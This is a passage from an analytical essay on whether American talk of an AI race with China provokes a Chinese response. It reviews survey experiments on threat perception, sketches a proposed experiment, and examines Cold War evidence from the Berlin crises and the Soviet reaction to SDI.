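But this result is weak evidence of how a government would set its budget. The respondents are mostly ordinary citizens who read for a minute or so and face no consequences for the opinions they state. The setting may also exaggerate the effect, since a speech probably matters less among a week of other news than alone on a screen. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) repeated several survey experiments with more or less background in the text and found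 that extra context weakened the effects.

Earlier exposure to threat language can hide its effect. Many Chinese respondents have already heard that Americans see AI as a race, so the experiment measures the effect of hearing it again. If earlier repetition changed their minds and one more repetition does nothing, the researchers will find no effect.

Random assignment also can't control what readers infer. Someone who reads the president's claim may conclude that American laboratories have built something new, or that another chip ban is coming. The claim would then change answers partly by changing beliefs about capabilities and export controls, which are the confounds random assignment was supposed to remove. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating the same facts about capabilities in every version of the text and by asking respondents afterwards what they assumed.

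If Chinese respondents censor themselves by giving safe, patriotic answers, those in both groups do so, and subtracting one group's results from the other's removes most of the distortion. This correction fails when a text about America makes people more cautious than a text about hospitals does, or when nearly everyone already chooses the most patriotic answer.

### Suspicion without any talk of AI

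Several experiments test for a security dilemma, in which each state arms to defend itself, fails to see how threatening this looks, and takes the other's reaction as proof that it is hostile. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran parallel experiments in China and the United States for *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024). According to Abbe's US Army War College monograph, *Perceiving a Competitor* (2026), respondents considered a confrontation in the South China Sea or around Hawaii, and some first had to think about how the other side saw the situation.

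American and Chinese respondents both thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively, but Chinese respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than Americans judged Chinese ones. Thinking about the other side's view made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more willing to escalate because they saw the American step as a sign of weakness.

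The researchers collected these answers in 2016, before most of the American talk about an AI race with China, so that talk can't have created the suspicion they found, though it may have added to it since. The results also complicate the advice to speak more gently, because if Chinese leaders think as these respondents did, they might read a calmer American speech as a loss of nerve. However, the experiment varied whether people thought about the other side's view, not how threatening the other side's language was.

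Other researchers have found that perspective-taking has more conciliatory effects. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, based on 6,292 respondents, found that encouraging people to see an issue from another country's perspective modestly raised support for agreements on climate change and nuclear nonproliferation, but only among people with weak party loyalties. A preprint, *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), reanalysed data from China and the United States on the South China Sea dispute and reports that perspective-taking reduces the wish to escalate. If the analysis pooled the two countries, a decrease in that wish among Americans could have hidden an increase among the Chinese.

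*Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) suggests why trying to understand a rival may not help. In a survey experiment with 839 people in the United States, half gave their own reasons for seeing climate change or illegal immigration as dangerous, and the other half guessed what worried people would say. Guessers who shared the worry did better than chance. Guessers who didn't share it landed in the range of real answers less often than chance would predict, although their wrong guesses were closer to that range than random wrong guesses were. A Chinese official who thinks AGI is a fantasy may similarly misjudge why Americans fear losing a race to build it, and attribute their alarm to a wish to contain China.

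Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tried four ways of calming people in both countries. They prompted respondents to consider

- whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones
- how much the two economies depend on each other
- nuclear weapons, which make a major war disastrous for both sides
- the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's.

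None of these easily reduced the sense of threat. Bell and Quek ran the experiment in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, so the result wasn't specific to one time. Any change in the general level of fear between those dates would be much harder to interpret, because the pandemic, the chip controls and ChatGPT could all have contributed, and none of them was randomly assigned.

This null result is about reassuring considerations, which may work differently from reassuring words from an American president. It also doesn't show that alarming words have no effect, since people may be easier to frighten than to calm. If so, the claim that threat language is self-fulfilling could be right about the past and still be a poor guide to policy now, because softer speeches would not undo the fear that earlier ones caused.

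### Hostile words about a trading partner

*How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade* (Schweinberger, 2022) gives some support to the idea that bad news affects people more than good news. It reports a November 2020 survey experiment with 4,181 people in China and the United States. Everyone read that their government was considering a trade agreement with another country, which had promised to honour it. The text had twelve versions, which combined four descriptions of that country (an ally, an adversary, the actual rival, China or the United States, or no description) with three treatments of its record on trade promises (a history of keeping them, a history of breaking them, or no mention).

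Respondents rated the agreement from −3 (strongly oppose) to 3 (strongly support). When Americans read nothing about past promises, their support averaged about 1.6 for an agreement with an ally and 1.1 for one with China. After they read about broken promises, those averages fell to about 0.4 and −0.1. These drops of about 1.2 points are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary of the overall fall as "about 30 percent". A record of kept promises raised support much less than broken promises lowered it. Chinese respondents showed the same pattern, but more weakly, and their initial support for the agreement was nearly 50% higher than Americans'.

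In a second task, respondents chose between two agreements whose partners differed in several ways at once. A partner's broken promises on military matters or human rights also made its trade agreement less attractive to Americans. Distrust in one area can therefore spread to another, so hostile talk about Taiwan or trade might affect how people see an AI agreement.

This experiment is one of the closest tests of the effect of words alone, because only the text differed between groups. But it didn't test a rival's hostile language, since Chinese respondents read that the United States had broken promises, not that an American leader had threatened or insulted China. They may have reacted to the alleged behaviour rather than to anyone's rhetoric. The experiment is better evidence about how a government's accusations against a rival affect that government's own public. Similarly, American politicians'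 warnings about China could make Americans less willing to cooperate with it, regardless of how people in Beijing view those warnings.

In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston analysed a survey experiment they ran in China in 2015. It tested ways for a Chinese leader to make concessions in a territorial crisis without losing public approval. Approval was lower than for a plain concession when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats, and nationalists and hawks reacted most strongly. It was higher when the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, cited the cost of conflict to development or accepted United Nations mediation.

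American threats could therefore harden Chinese policy even if nobody in China believed that AGI was decisive. A leader who slowed AI development just after an American president vowed to win might seem to have given in. This finding counts against the deterrence account, at least as far as public opinion matters. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because a military threat in a territorial dispute is blunter than talk of a technology race, and the public would notice sooner if its government gave up an island than if it cancelled a training run.

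### Words compared with behaviour

A government usually gives speeches and imposes export controls in the same year, but survey experiments can vary words and actions separately. In *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, Powers and Strange (2023) described an imaginary, undemocratic rising power to American think-tank staff and members of the American public. They varied its statements about the international order independently of its conduct in foreign aid and investment. Each could suggest that the country accepted the existing order or wanted to change it.

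Cooperative conduct generally reduced the sense of threat more than cooperative statements did. When conduct was already cooperative, friendly statements could reduce the sense of threat substantially further. Think-tank staff and the public reacted similarly.

If threats work like reassurances, chip controls should alarm Beijing more than speeches do, and the speeches should matter most when the controls seem to confirm them. Studying the two separately would then miss part of the effect. The comparison with reassurances is very uncertain, though, because Powers and Strange studied how Americans respond to a rising power's economic policy, and the self-fulfilling claim is about the rising power's response. Schweinberger's results also suggest that good and bad news don't have equal and opposite effects.

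Myrick and Wang (2024), in *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, tested another claim about American politics and its rivals, that bitter division between Republicans and Democrats encourages adversaries to be more aggressive. They compared public opinion with government actions. In March 2022 they surveyed 2,046 adults in mainland China. Half first read four screens about American polarization, with pictures and text adapted from *People's Daily*. The others went straight to the questions.

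As intended, the text made readers less likely to think that the two American parties often agree, but it had no detectable effect on how assertive they wanted China to be towards the United States. Assuming that answers on the five-point scale had a typical spread of about 0.9 points, the margin of error was about 0.08 points, so the experiment could have detected quite a small effect. Respondents also didn't become more assertive about Taiwan or the South China Sea, the two issues that they considered more important to China than to the United States.

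Myrick and Wang then studied how eight rival governments, including China's, behaved after rioters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They used a database of events drawn from news reports to compare the change in each government's conduct towards the United States with the change in its conduct towards other countries. The rivals became slightly more hostile to the United States, mostly in their statements, and the effect lasted no more than two weeks. On 7 January the database recorded 13 Chinese actions towards the United States, of which five were accusations, criticisms or denunciations.

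These findings do not show that threat framing has no effect, because polarization is not a threat framing. A Chinese reader who would be frightened by an American vow to win might be reassured by an account of American dysfunction. The method would still be useful for studying AI because it can show whether a verbal reaction leads to action. Researchers would have to track budgets and instructions to ministries for much longer than 60 days, the longest period that Myrick and Wang examined. That longer period would include more of the other events that make the timing studies hard to interpret.

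### From citizens to leaders

Most of these respondents will never make foreign policy. To test how much this matters, Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared the effects of 162 treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public. In *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz report that the elites were people such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. They also report that the difference between the effects on elites and the public was statistically significant for only 19 of the 162 treatments (11.7%) after a correction for multiple comparisons.

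The other 143 differences were not necessarily zero. Elite samples tend to be small, which makes estimates imprecise. Suppose an experiment has 100 officials and 1,000 citizens, and half of each group reads the treatment. The margin of error for the difference between the two effects is then about 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of individual answers). Many treatments have smaller effects than that, so the experiment would often find no significant difference even if a text clearly moved the public and officials ignored it.

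Even so, the analysis is a good reason not to dismiss experiments on the public as irrelevant to leaders. Kertzer also found that much of the difference between elites' and citizens' foreign policy attitudes came from the makeup of the two groups rather than from elites' expertise. If officials are older and more often male than the public, for example, ordinary citizens of the same age and sex would also differ from the public in some of the same ways.

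Chinese leaders could still differ from both groups. They have intelligence reports about American laboratories, so they learn less from a public speech. They may also know that the speaker wanted votes or a contract. Both reasons suggest that they react less than citizens do. However, *The Damocles Delusion* finds that a sense of their state's power makes people rely more on gut feeling and therefore see more threats. Its evidence comes from experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and American records from the Cold War. By the paper's reasoning, the leaders of a rising China might react more strongly than a weak state's leaders would.

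Leaders also decide in groups. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases that favour confrontation. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's determination than individuals did, and changed it less after new information. If the Politburo works the same way, American speeches may have mattered most when its members were first forming a view of American intentions. A speech in 2026, whether alarming or calm, would then have little effect.

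Public opinion might also influence Chinese policy even if leaders don't share it. Myrick and Wang cite evidence that Chinese officials respond to the public under some conditions, partly because the Party relies on nationalism for support. But the government can also influence the public. Samuel Chan and Quek (2024), in *Managing Nationalism*, found that its methods of persuasion could make citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though their feelings about the rival didn't always change. These methods worked less well on very patriotic citizens. The government could therefore probably resist some public pressure to race if it wanted to.

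### An experiment on AI race language

None of these experiments tested how Chinese respondents, or officials in any country, react to American talk of an AI race. A direct test would need to compare reactions to that talk with reactions to a new capability and to a chip rule. One possible design uses six versions of a short news report.

| Version | What the American official says | Other news in the report |
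|---|---|---|
| Baseline | AI will help medicine and industry | None |
| Race talk | AGI is a decisive weapon and America must get it first | None |
| Calm talk | There is no race to AGI | None |
| Capability | Same as baseline | An American model finds serious flaws in banking software |
| Race talk and capability | Same as race talk | The same model and flaws |
| Chip rule | Same as baseline | Washington bans another class of chips |

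Researchers would measure each effect against the baseline group. The calm version would test whether calm language reduces fear as much as harsh language raises it. The combined version would test whether race talk has a larger effect when there is also a new capability. As a hypothetical example, suppose race talk alone raises support for a crash programme by 0.10 points on a seven-point scale, the capability alone by 0.40, and both together by 0.70. Race talk then adds 0.30 points when there is a new capability but only 0.10 when there isn't.

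With 1,500 people per version (9,000 in all) and a typical spread of 1.5 points, the margin of error would be about 0.11 points for each single effect and about 0.15 for the difference between 0.30 and 0.10. The invented effect of race talk alone would be too small to distinguish from zero, even in a survey this large, but the combined effect would be clear.

The result could depend on the chosen examples, since a dramatic hacking model would provoke a stronger reaction than a feeble speech. The software should therefore draw each speech and each capability at random from a list of real ones, chosen before the survey begins. With real texts, researchers also avoid deceiving respondents. Race talk could include the US-China Commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project, and calm talk could include Sriram Krishnan's remark that the idea of imminent AGI was a distraction. The Chinese translation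 would have to explain what AGI means, since the usual Chinese term is ambiguous.

A smaller version could use the American renaming of September 2026. Two groups would read the same description of an American data centre, including its chips and budget, except that one text would call it an "artificial intelligence" project and the other a "super intelligence" project. Any difference in the answers would come from the name and what readers think it implies.

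To measure support for a race, the survey should ask respondents to divide 100 yuan of public money between training the largest possible models, making chips, spreading AI through the economy and making it safe. Asking whether China should do more on AI would be too vague. The strong form of the claim that race talk is self-fulfilling predicts that such talk will move money to the largest models. The survey should also ask whether China should accept a limit on the largest training runs if the United States did the same. Other questions would cover how advanced respondents think American AI is, whether AGI would be decisive and whether Americans believe it would be. The answers would help show whether race talk works by changing what people believe about AGI or only what they believe about American intentions.

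Researchers should also ask about cooperation with Europe. In *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, Steinberg and Tan (2023) argue that protectionism by one country can reduce support for trade with all countries. They draw on three survey experiments in China between 2019 and 2021. Talk of an AI race might similarly make people less willing to share AI research with countries that had never mentioned a race. A second survey two weeks later would show whether any of these effects last.

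Officials are harder to recruit. A Chinese university could invite the civil servants who take its public administration courses and ask them to revise a draft AI budget after reading one of the reports. That would be closer to their real work than an opinion question, though few of them would hold posts close to the Politburo. American officials could do the same task with reports of Chinese statements and capabilities. Lin and Ralston's survey of American policymakers reached 255 people. A sample of that size, split between a baseline and a race-talk version, would give a margin of error of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so it could detect a strong reaction to a rival's words but would probably miss a modest one.

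## Cold War cases where the rival's records were opened

Unlike exercises in which officials revise an invented budget for a researcher, government archives hold memos about decisions on which a great deal depended. A historian can use them to check whether a foreign speech reached the leaders, what their advisers made of it, which programmes they approved and whether money followed. The papers also show when each programme began, which often settles whether a speech could have caused it. No outsider can make these checks for China's AI policy, so the Cold War is the nearest substitute.

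Archives can also correct or replace memories. Podvig (2013) notes that Soviet memoirs about Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme were ambiguous, which left plenty of room for ideological readings until researchers obtained documents from the time.

### What moved the White House over Berlin

Between 1958 and 1963 the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used over 18,000 declassified documents to work out which kinds of Soviet signal changed American minds. They built four weekly series:

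- public statements, from broadcasts and press releases that a CIA service translated
- private statements, from State Department cables about conversations with Soviet officials
- material actions, meaning hostile military events in the *New York Times*
- White House documents expressing concern about Soviet resolve, or willingness to use force over Berlin.

Katagiri and Min split the documents into 300-word passages and coded several hundred from each archive by hand. They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to code the rest from the words they contained. Finally, they used regressions to predict each week's White House concern from that week's signals and from the concern of earlier weeks.

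Material actions influenced the White House most, followed by private statements and then public ones. Public statements also varied more in how much resolve they expressed. Katagiri and Min's explanation is that a public speech has to satisfy allies, citizens and rivals at once, and that it reaches officials who have hundreds of other things to read.

If Chinese officials interpret American signals the way American officials interpreted Soviet ones, they will probably give more weight to a diplomat's private warning than to a presidential address, and more weight to an export control than to either, because it is a material action. American talk of an AI race may be an even less reliable signal than Soviet talk about Berlin was, because so much of it is aimed at Americans.

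Some of the ranking could be an artefact. If the program made more mistakes on public statements than on private ones, the errors would have weakened the measured effect of public words. Officials also have to write memos when a convoy is halted, so a jump in memos partly measures workload. The "actions" were mostly small. In Katagiri and Min's April 2018 draft, 81 of the 91 were cases of East German or Soviet forces detaining or stopping military transports. The finding is more striking because such minor incidents outweighed public threats, but it is weak evidence of how a government would react to something as large as the chip controls.

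The study measures perceptions of resolve, not arms spending, and officials can become more worried about Soviet intentions in Berlin without their government ordering more missiles. The regressions also estimate the effect of one more statement in one week, so they could miss a belief that built up over years of similar statements. Many people imagine that talk of an AI race affects China in this gradual way.

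Actions can be misread too. Katagiri and Min recount that in October 1973 the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to show resolve during a Middle East war. Many Soviet leaders were puzzled and concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from Watergate. Chinese leaders could misread an export control in the same way.

### What Reagan's speech set off in Moscow

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced a plan for defences against ballistic missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He presented it as a way to "counter the awesome Soviet missile threat", so the speech combined a threat framing with a promised technology. The US didn't formally set up the programme until 1984, so for most of a year the Soviet government was reacting to little more than the speech.

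In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructs the Soviet reaction to Reagan's Star Wars speech, mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Central Committee's secretary for the defence industry. Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to upset the strategic balance. In August 1983 they proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and stopped testing anti-satellite weapons. According to Podvig, both moves continued earlier Soviet efforts and also reflected a campaign by scientists who had drafted their appeal before the speech, though an event study might count both as responses to it.

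In private, the Soviet government did very little. The commission that oversaw weapons production planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, none on a subject linked to SDI. It did ask a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess beam weapons, and the group concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. The speech by itself therefore produced denunciations and a sceptical report. But the Soviet planning system was slow, so a larger response may still have been coming.

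On 15 July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two enormous research and development programmes. D-20 covered ground-based missile defence, and SK-1000 covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. They were supposed to give the Soviet Union the technology for a layered defence by 1995, in case it decided to build one. On paper, they matched the American programme almost item by item.

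Most of the items were old. SK-1000 included virtually every Soviet launcher and satellite project of the day, including the Mir space station, and Podvig suspects the industry bundled them with the anti-SDI work to get more reliable funding. The table lists some of the main weapons projects of the period, including two outside the July 1985 package.

| Project | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Skif, an orbiting laser to attack satellites | 1976 | A test craft failed to reach orbit in 1987 and work stopped |
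| A-135, missile defence for Moscow | Approved in 1978 | Entered experimental service in 1989 |
| Kontakt, an anti-satellite rocket carried by a fighter | November 1984 | The rocket never reached flight tests |
| Naryad-V, a ground-based anti-satellite system | July 1985 | One interceptor test, in 1990 |
| Kamin, space mines | July 1985 | Probably ended with the Soviet Union |
| Albatros, a missile with a gliding warhead | February 1987 | The warhead flew twice in 1990 and again in 2004 |

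Podvig finds that most projects in the package never got beyond paper research, and that those that did were among the cheapest. He finds no evidence in the documents that SDI substantially increased the burden of Soviet military spending. In the terms used for China earlier, *Y*₁ looked very large in the summer of 1985, but *Y*₀ would have been nearly as large. Anyone counting Soviet missile defence projects that year without knowing their start dates would have badly overestimated SDI's effect.

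Kontakt shows a more direct reaction. The leadership approved it on 27 November 1984, two weeks after the second American test of a similar weapon. Two weeks is too short to design such a project, but the Americans had been developing their weapon for some time, and Podvig has no doubt that Kontakt was a response to it. The industry promoted Kontakt with what Podvig calls a proven argument, that the Soviet Union had to have whatever the United States had. It did not present the system as an answer to SDI.

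### Lobbies, lasers and cheap countermeasures

A threat framing can affect a rival's spending even if its leaders don't believe the threat, although the self-fulfilling claim normally assumes that they do. Soviet arms makers were enthusiastic about SDI because it helped them sell projects they already wanted. Sceptical experts didn't stop them, partly because the experts' own reports recommended more research on beam weapons, and political leaders who worried that such systems would be destabilising had no alternative to offer in 1985. In China, a chip company or a state laboratory could similarly quote American talk of an AI race in a funding request without anyone in the Politburo believing that AGI is decisive. Researchers would miss this effect if they looked only for evidence that leaders felt threatened.

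The alternative came from arms control. Two days after Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986, the Politburo asked for proposals to speed up work on countermeasures, ways to get missiles past an American shield or disable it. The resulting plans included engines that burned out faster, missiles that rotated so a laser couldn't heat one spot, and new decoys. These were fairly cheap and mostly used proven technology. Moscow never carried out the main package, which was a contingency plan, but having it gave leaders enough confidence to negotiate cuts.

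Meanwhile, the expensive projects began to cause political problems. In early 1987, officials removed the weapon-related experiments from the Skif test craft because those experiments would have undermined the Soviet position on space weapons. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment.

A study of the Soviet response to SDI would have reached different conclusions depending on when it ended. In 1985 it would have found a plan to match SDI, but by late 1987 it would have found the government neglecting its own space lasers while improving its missiles. China's response to American AI policy could also differ in kind from the American effort, such as by producing cheaper models or finding ways to interfere with data centres.

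### Where historians disagree

Some historians believe SDI forced Moscow to make concessions by confronting it with a race it couldn't afford. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, has long felt that it played some part in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Other historians attribute the Soviet change of course to domestic developments. The first view resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that an unmistakable American lead in AI would bring China to negotiate.

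The Kataev papers count against that view. The two governments agreed in November 1984 to resume arms talks, but the internal Soviet estimates Podvig examined didn't specifically consider SDI until about 1985. He also found no sign that Moscow ever thought of trading its missiles for limits on SDI. It was prepared to postpone cuts until Washington reconsidered the programme. At Reykjavik it offered deep cuts, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to restrict SDI. Podvig concludes that SDI hindered disarmament and strengthened the people in Moscow who benefited from an arms race.

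Other evidence suggests that Soviet fear was greater than Podvig's account of cheap countermeasures implies. In *The strategic offense initiative?*, Westwick (2008) argues that Soviet officials feared SDI's lasers as offensive weapons that could strike targets on the ground almost instantly. American physicists who studied the idea for the State Department judged such weapons feasible but much less useful than nuclear missiles. Moscow's negotiators nevertheless kept asking for a ban on them. The Soviet scientist Roald Sagdeev thought both countries had been fooled: "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it." Podvig says the Soviet side effectively dropped the issue of missile defence in 1987, but Westwick finds that it still linked SDI to the talks on long-range weapons until 1989.

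If Sagdeev was right, American salesmanship did have an effect in Moscow. But Westwick's evidence suggests that calmer words may not be enough. In June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that each side judges a weapon "by its capabilities, but not by public statements regarding its mission". Reagan replied that the United States had no intention of using its defences to gain an advantage. At Reykjavik the Soviet side was still unwilling to trust that assurance.

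The records don't fully separate the effect of the SDI speech from other causes. By 1985 SDI was also a funded programme, and Moscow was worried about new American missiles in Europe and the possible end of a treaty limiting long-range weapons. Kataev worked on the defence industry, so his papers may document its lobbying better than the fears of Politburo members. Podvig found no direct evidence that SDI led the government to accelerate Skif in 1984. He thinks the most likely reason was the coming launch of a new heavy rocket, though SDI probably made such projects easier to sell, an influence that documents rarely record.

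### Feeling threatened because one feels strong

A government's sense of its own power can also make it more fearful, independently of what a rival says. *The Damocles Delusion*, by the political scientist Caleb Pomeroy, traces this effect in American records and in experiments. Pomeroy collected 300 volumes of the State Department's official documentary history, covering 1945 to 1988 and more than 142 million words. Many of the documents were originally secret, so their writers had less reason to perform for the public.

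The analysis uses word embeddings, which give each word a list of numbers (300 of them here) based on the words that appear within six words of it. Words that keep similar company get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. Pomeroy calculated

similarity(US strength, threat) − similarity(US weakness, threat),

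where each term averages over several words, such as "strong", "weak" and "hostile". If weakness makes officials afraid, as most theories of international relations imply, the difference should be negative. It was positive for threats from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong.

The documents record a National Security Council meeting in March 1970 at which Richard Nixon called the United States the strongest nation in the world and a senior Pentagon official listed Soviet weapons that might endanger American missiles, bombers and cities. The records also fit Pomeroy's gut-feeling explanation. Words for American strength were 0.048 closer to words such as "feel" and "instinct" than words for weakness were, and controlling for those words weakened the link between strength and threat.

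This is a correlation, and the choice of words may account for part of it. The strength list includes the stem of "capable", which would normally also catch "capability", a word analysts use constantly when writing about weapons. The weakness list includes "incapable" and "powerless", which they seldom use. Pomeroy averaged the terms with "us", "we" and "our" to keep the focus on American power, but this may not remove the problem, because a memo comparing two arsenals will mention strength and threats together even if its author feels no fear.

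Pomeroy found the same pattern in a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, in which those who thought Russian power was growing saw more of a threat from the United States, NATO and Ukraine. This is another possible confound for studies of China, because Chinese power and American talk of an AI race have both grown since 2017. If growing power makes officials more fearful, Chinese officials would have expressed more alarm in documents over those years even if American rhetoric had no effect on them.

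### Estimating action and reaction from dated events

Some researchers have tried to estimate how rivals answer each other over decades. They give every reported event between two countries a score for how cooperative or hostile it was, add up the scores for each month or quarter, and look for patterns. Goldstein and Freeman (1990), in *Three-Way Street*, did this for the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 onwards, using three sets of events data and a method called vector autoregression. In a simplified form with two countries, one of its equations would be

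*C*ₜ = *a* + *b*·*C*ₜ₋₁ + *c*·*A*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ.

Here *C*ₜ is China's conduct towards the United States in period *t*, and *A*ₜ₋₁ is American conduct towards China one period earlier. The coefficient *b* measures routine, the tendency of a bureaucracy to do what it did last time, and *c* measures reciprocity. A second equation models American conduct in the same way, and the full version adds the Soviet Union.

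Goldstein and Freeman (1991) found in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* that all three powers' behaviour was a fairly stable mix of routine and reciprocity. They criticised earlier studies for measurement errors, badly specified models and too little attention to China. Their results support the idea that rivals respond to each other, but they don't show that rivals respond to words in particular, because event scores usually put speeches and troop movements on one scale.

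Events data also depend on what becomes public. *Three-Way Street* examines in detail six cooperative initiatives, including Gorbachev's suspension of nuclear tests in July 1985. The Soviet leadership secretly approved D-20 and SK-1000 that same month, so events data scored from newspapers would show Soviet restraint and miss the approvals.

A common cause can also be mistaken for reciprocity. Suppose new AI systems appear at irregular intervals. American officials talk about each one immediately, and Chinese ministries, which take longer to write policy, respond to it a quarter later. Chinese policy will then follow American talk, and the equation will show reciprocity even though neither country is paying attention to the other.

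The size of the error is easy to work out. Let *S* be the importance of each quarter's new systems. American talk is *S* + *u*, where *u* is talk that has nothing to do with new systems and varies as much as *S* does. Chinese policy in the next quarter equals *S*. If the quarters are unrelated to one another, the estimated coefficient is

*c* = var(*S*) / (var(*S*) + var(*u*)) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5,

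when the true effect of American talk is zero. Adding a perfect measure of new capabilities to the equation would bring *c* down to zero. But suppose the researcher has only a rough index, with errors that vary as much as *S* itself. Then *c* falls to 1/3, and a third of a unit of imaginary influence survives a sensible attempt to control for capabilities.

The Cold War had common causes of this kind. Soviet engineers began working on high-power lasers for missile defence long before Reagan's speech, and the main programme, Terra-3, ended in 1978 after failing to reach the performance needed to stop a warhead. Once powerful lasers existed, engineers in both countries could see the military possibilities for themselves. Two such programmes might look like an arms race in which each step provoked the next, even if advances in laser physics mostly drove both.

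A government that foresees its rival's programme may start its own first, so the response comes before the programme that prompted it. A model that includes only delayed reactions would miss the rival's influence or attribute it to the wrong country.

### How far the comparison reaches

Missiles were easier to observe than AI is. Katagiri and Min note that American officials struggled to judge Soviet intentions but had a much clearer picture of Soviet capabilities, which were more tangible and easier to spy on. An AI company can keep its best model inside its own data centres, and a satellite photograph of the building won't show what the model can do. Chinese leaders may therefore rely more on American statements to judge American AI than Soviet leaders did to judge American missiles. If so, the Cold War cases understate how much statements about AI affect a rival's response.

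Missiles had no civilian use, so a sudden increase in their number was plainly a military decision. AI spending, by contrast, would grow in both countries even without any rivalry.

The largest difference between the Cold War cases and AI is who builds the technology. Soviet weapons bureaus belonged to ministries and needed decrees from the Central Committee, which is why researchers could learn so much from one adviser's papers. Companies now build most advanced AI in both countries. If a Chinese laboratory speeds up after its staff read an American essay, the evidence will be in its internal messages rather than in a Party archive. The American speakers also differ. Reagan controlled the programme he announced, whereas a chief executive who talks about beating China may have no influence over export controls or the defence budget.

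Historians will also have to wait for the Chinese records. The Kataev papers ended up at the Hoover Institution in California, and in 2013, thirty years after Reagan's speech, Podvig still described a clear view of the Soviet side as recent. On the same timetable, the Chinese papers on the AI Action Plan of 2025 would become available in about 2055.
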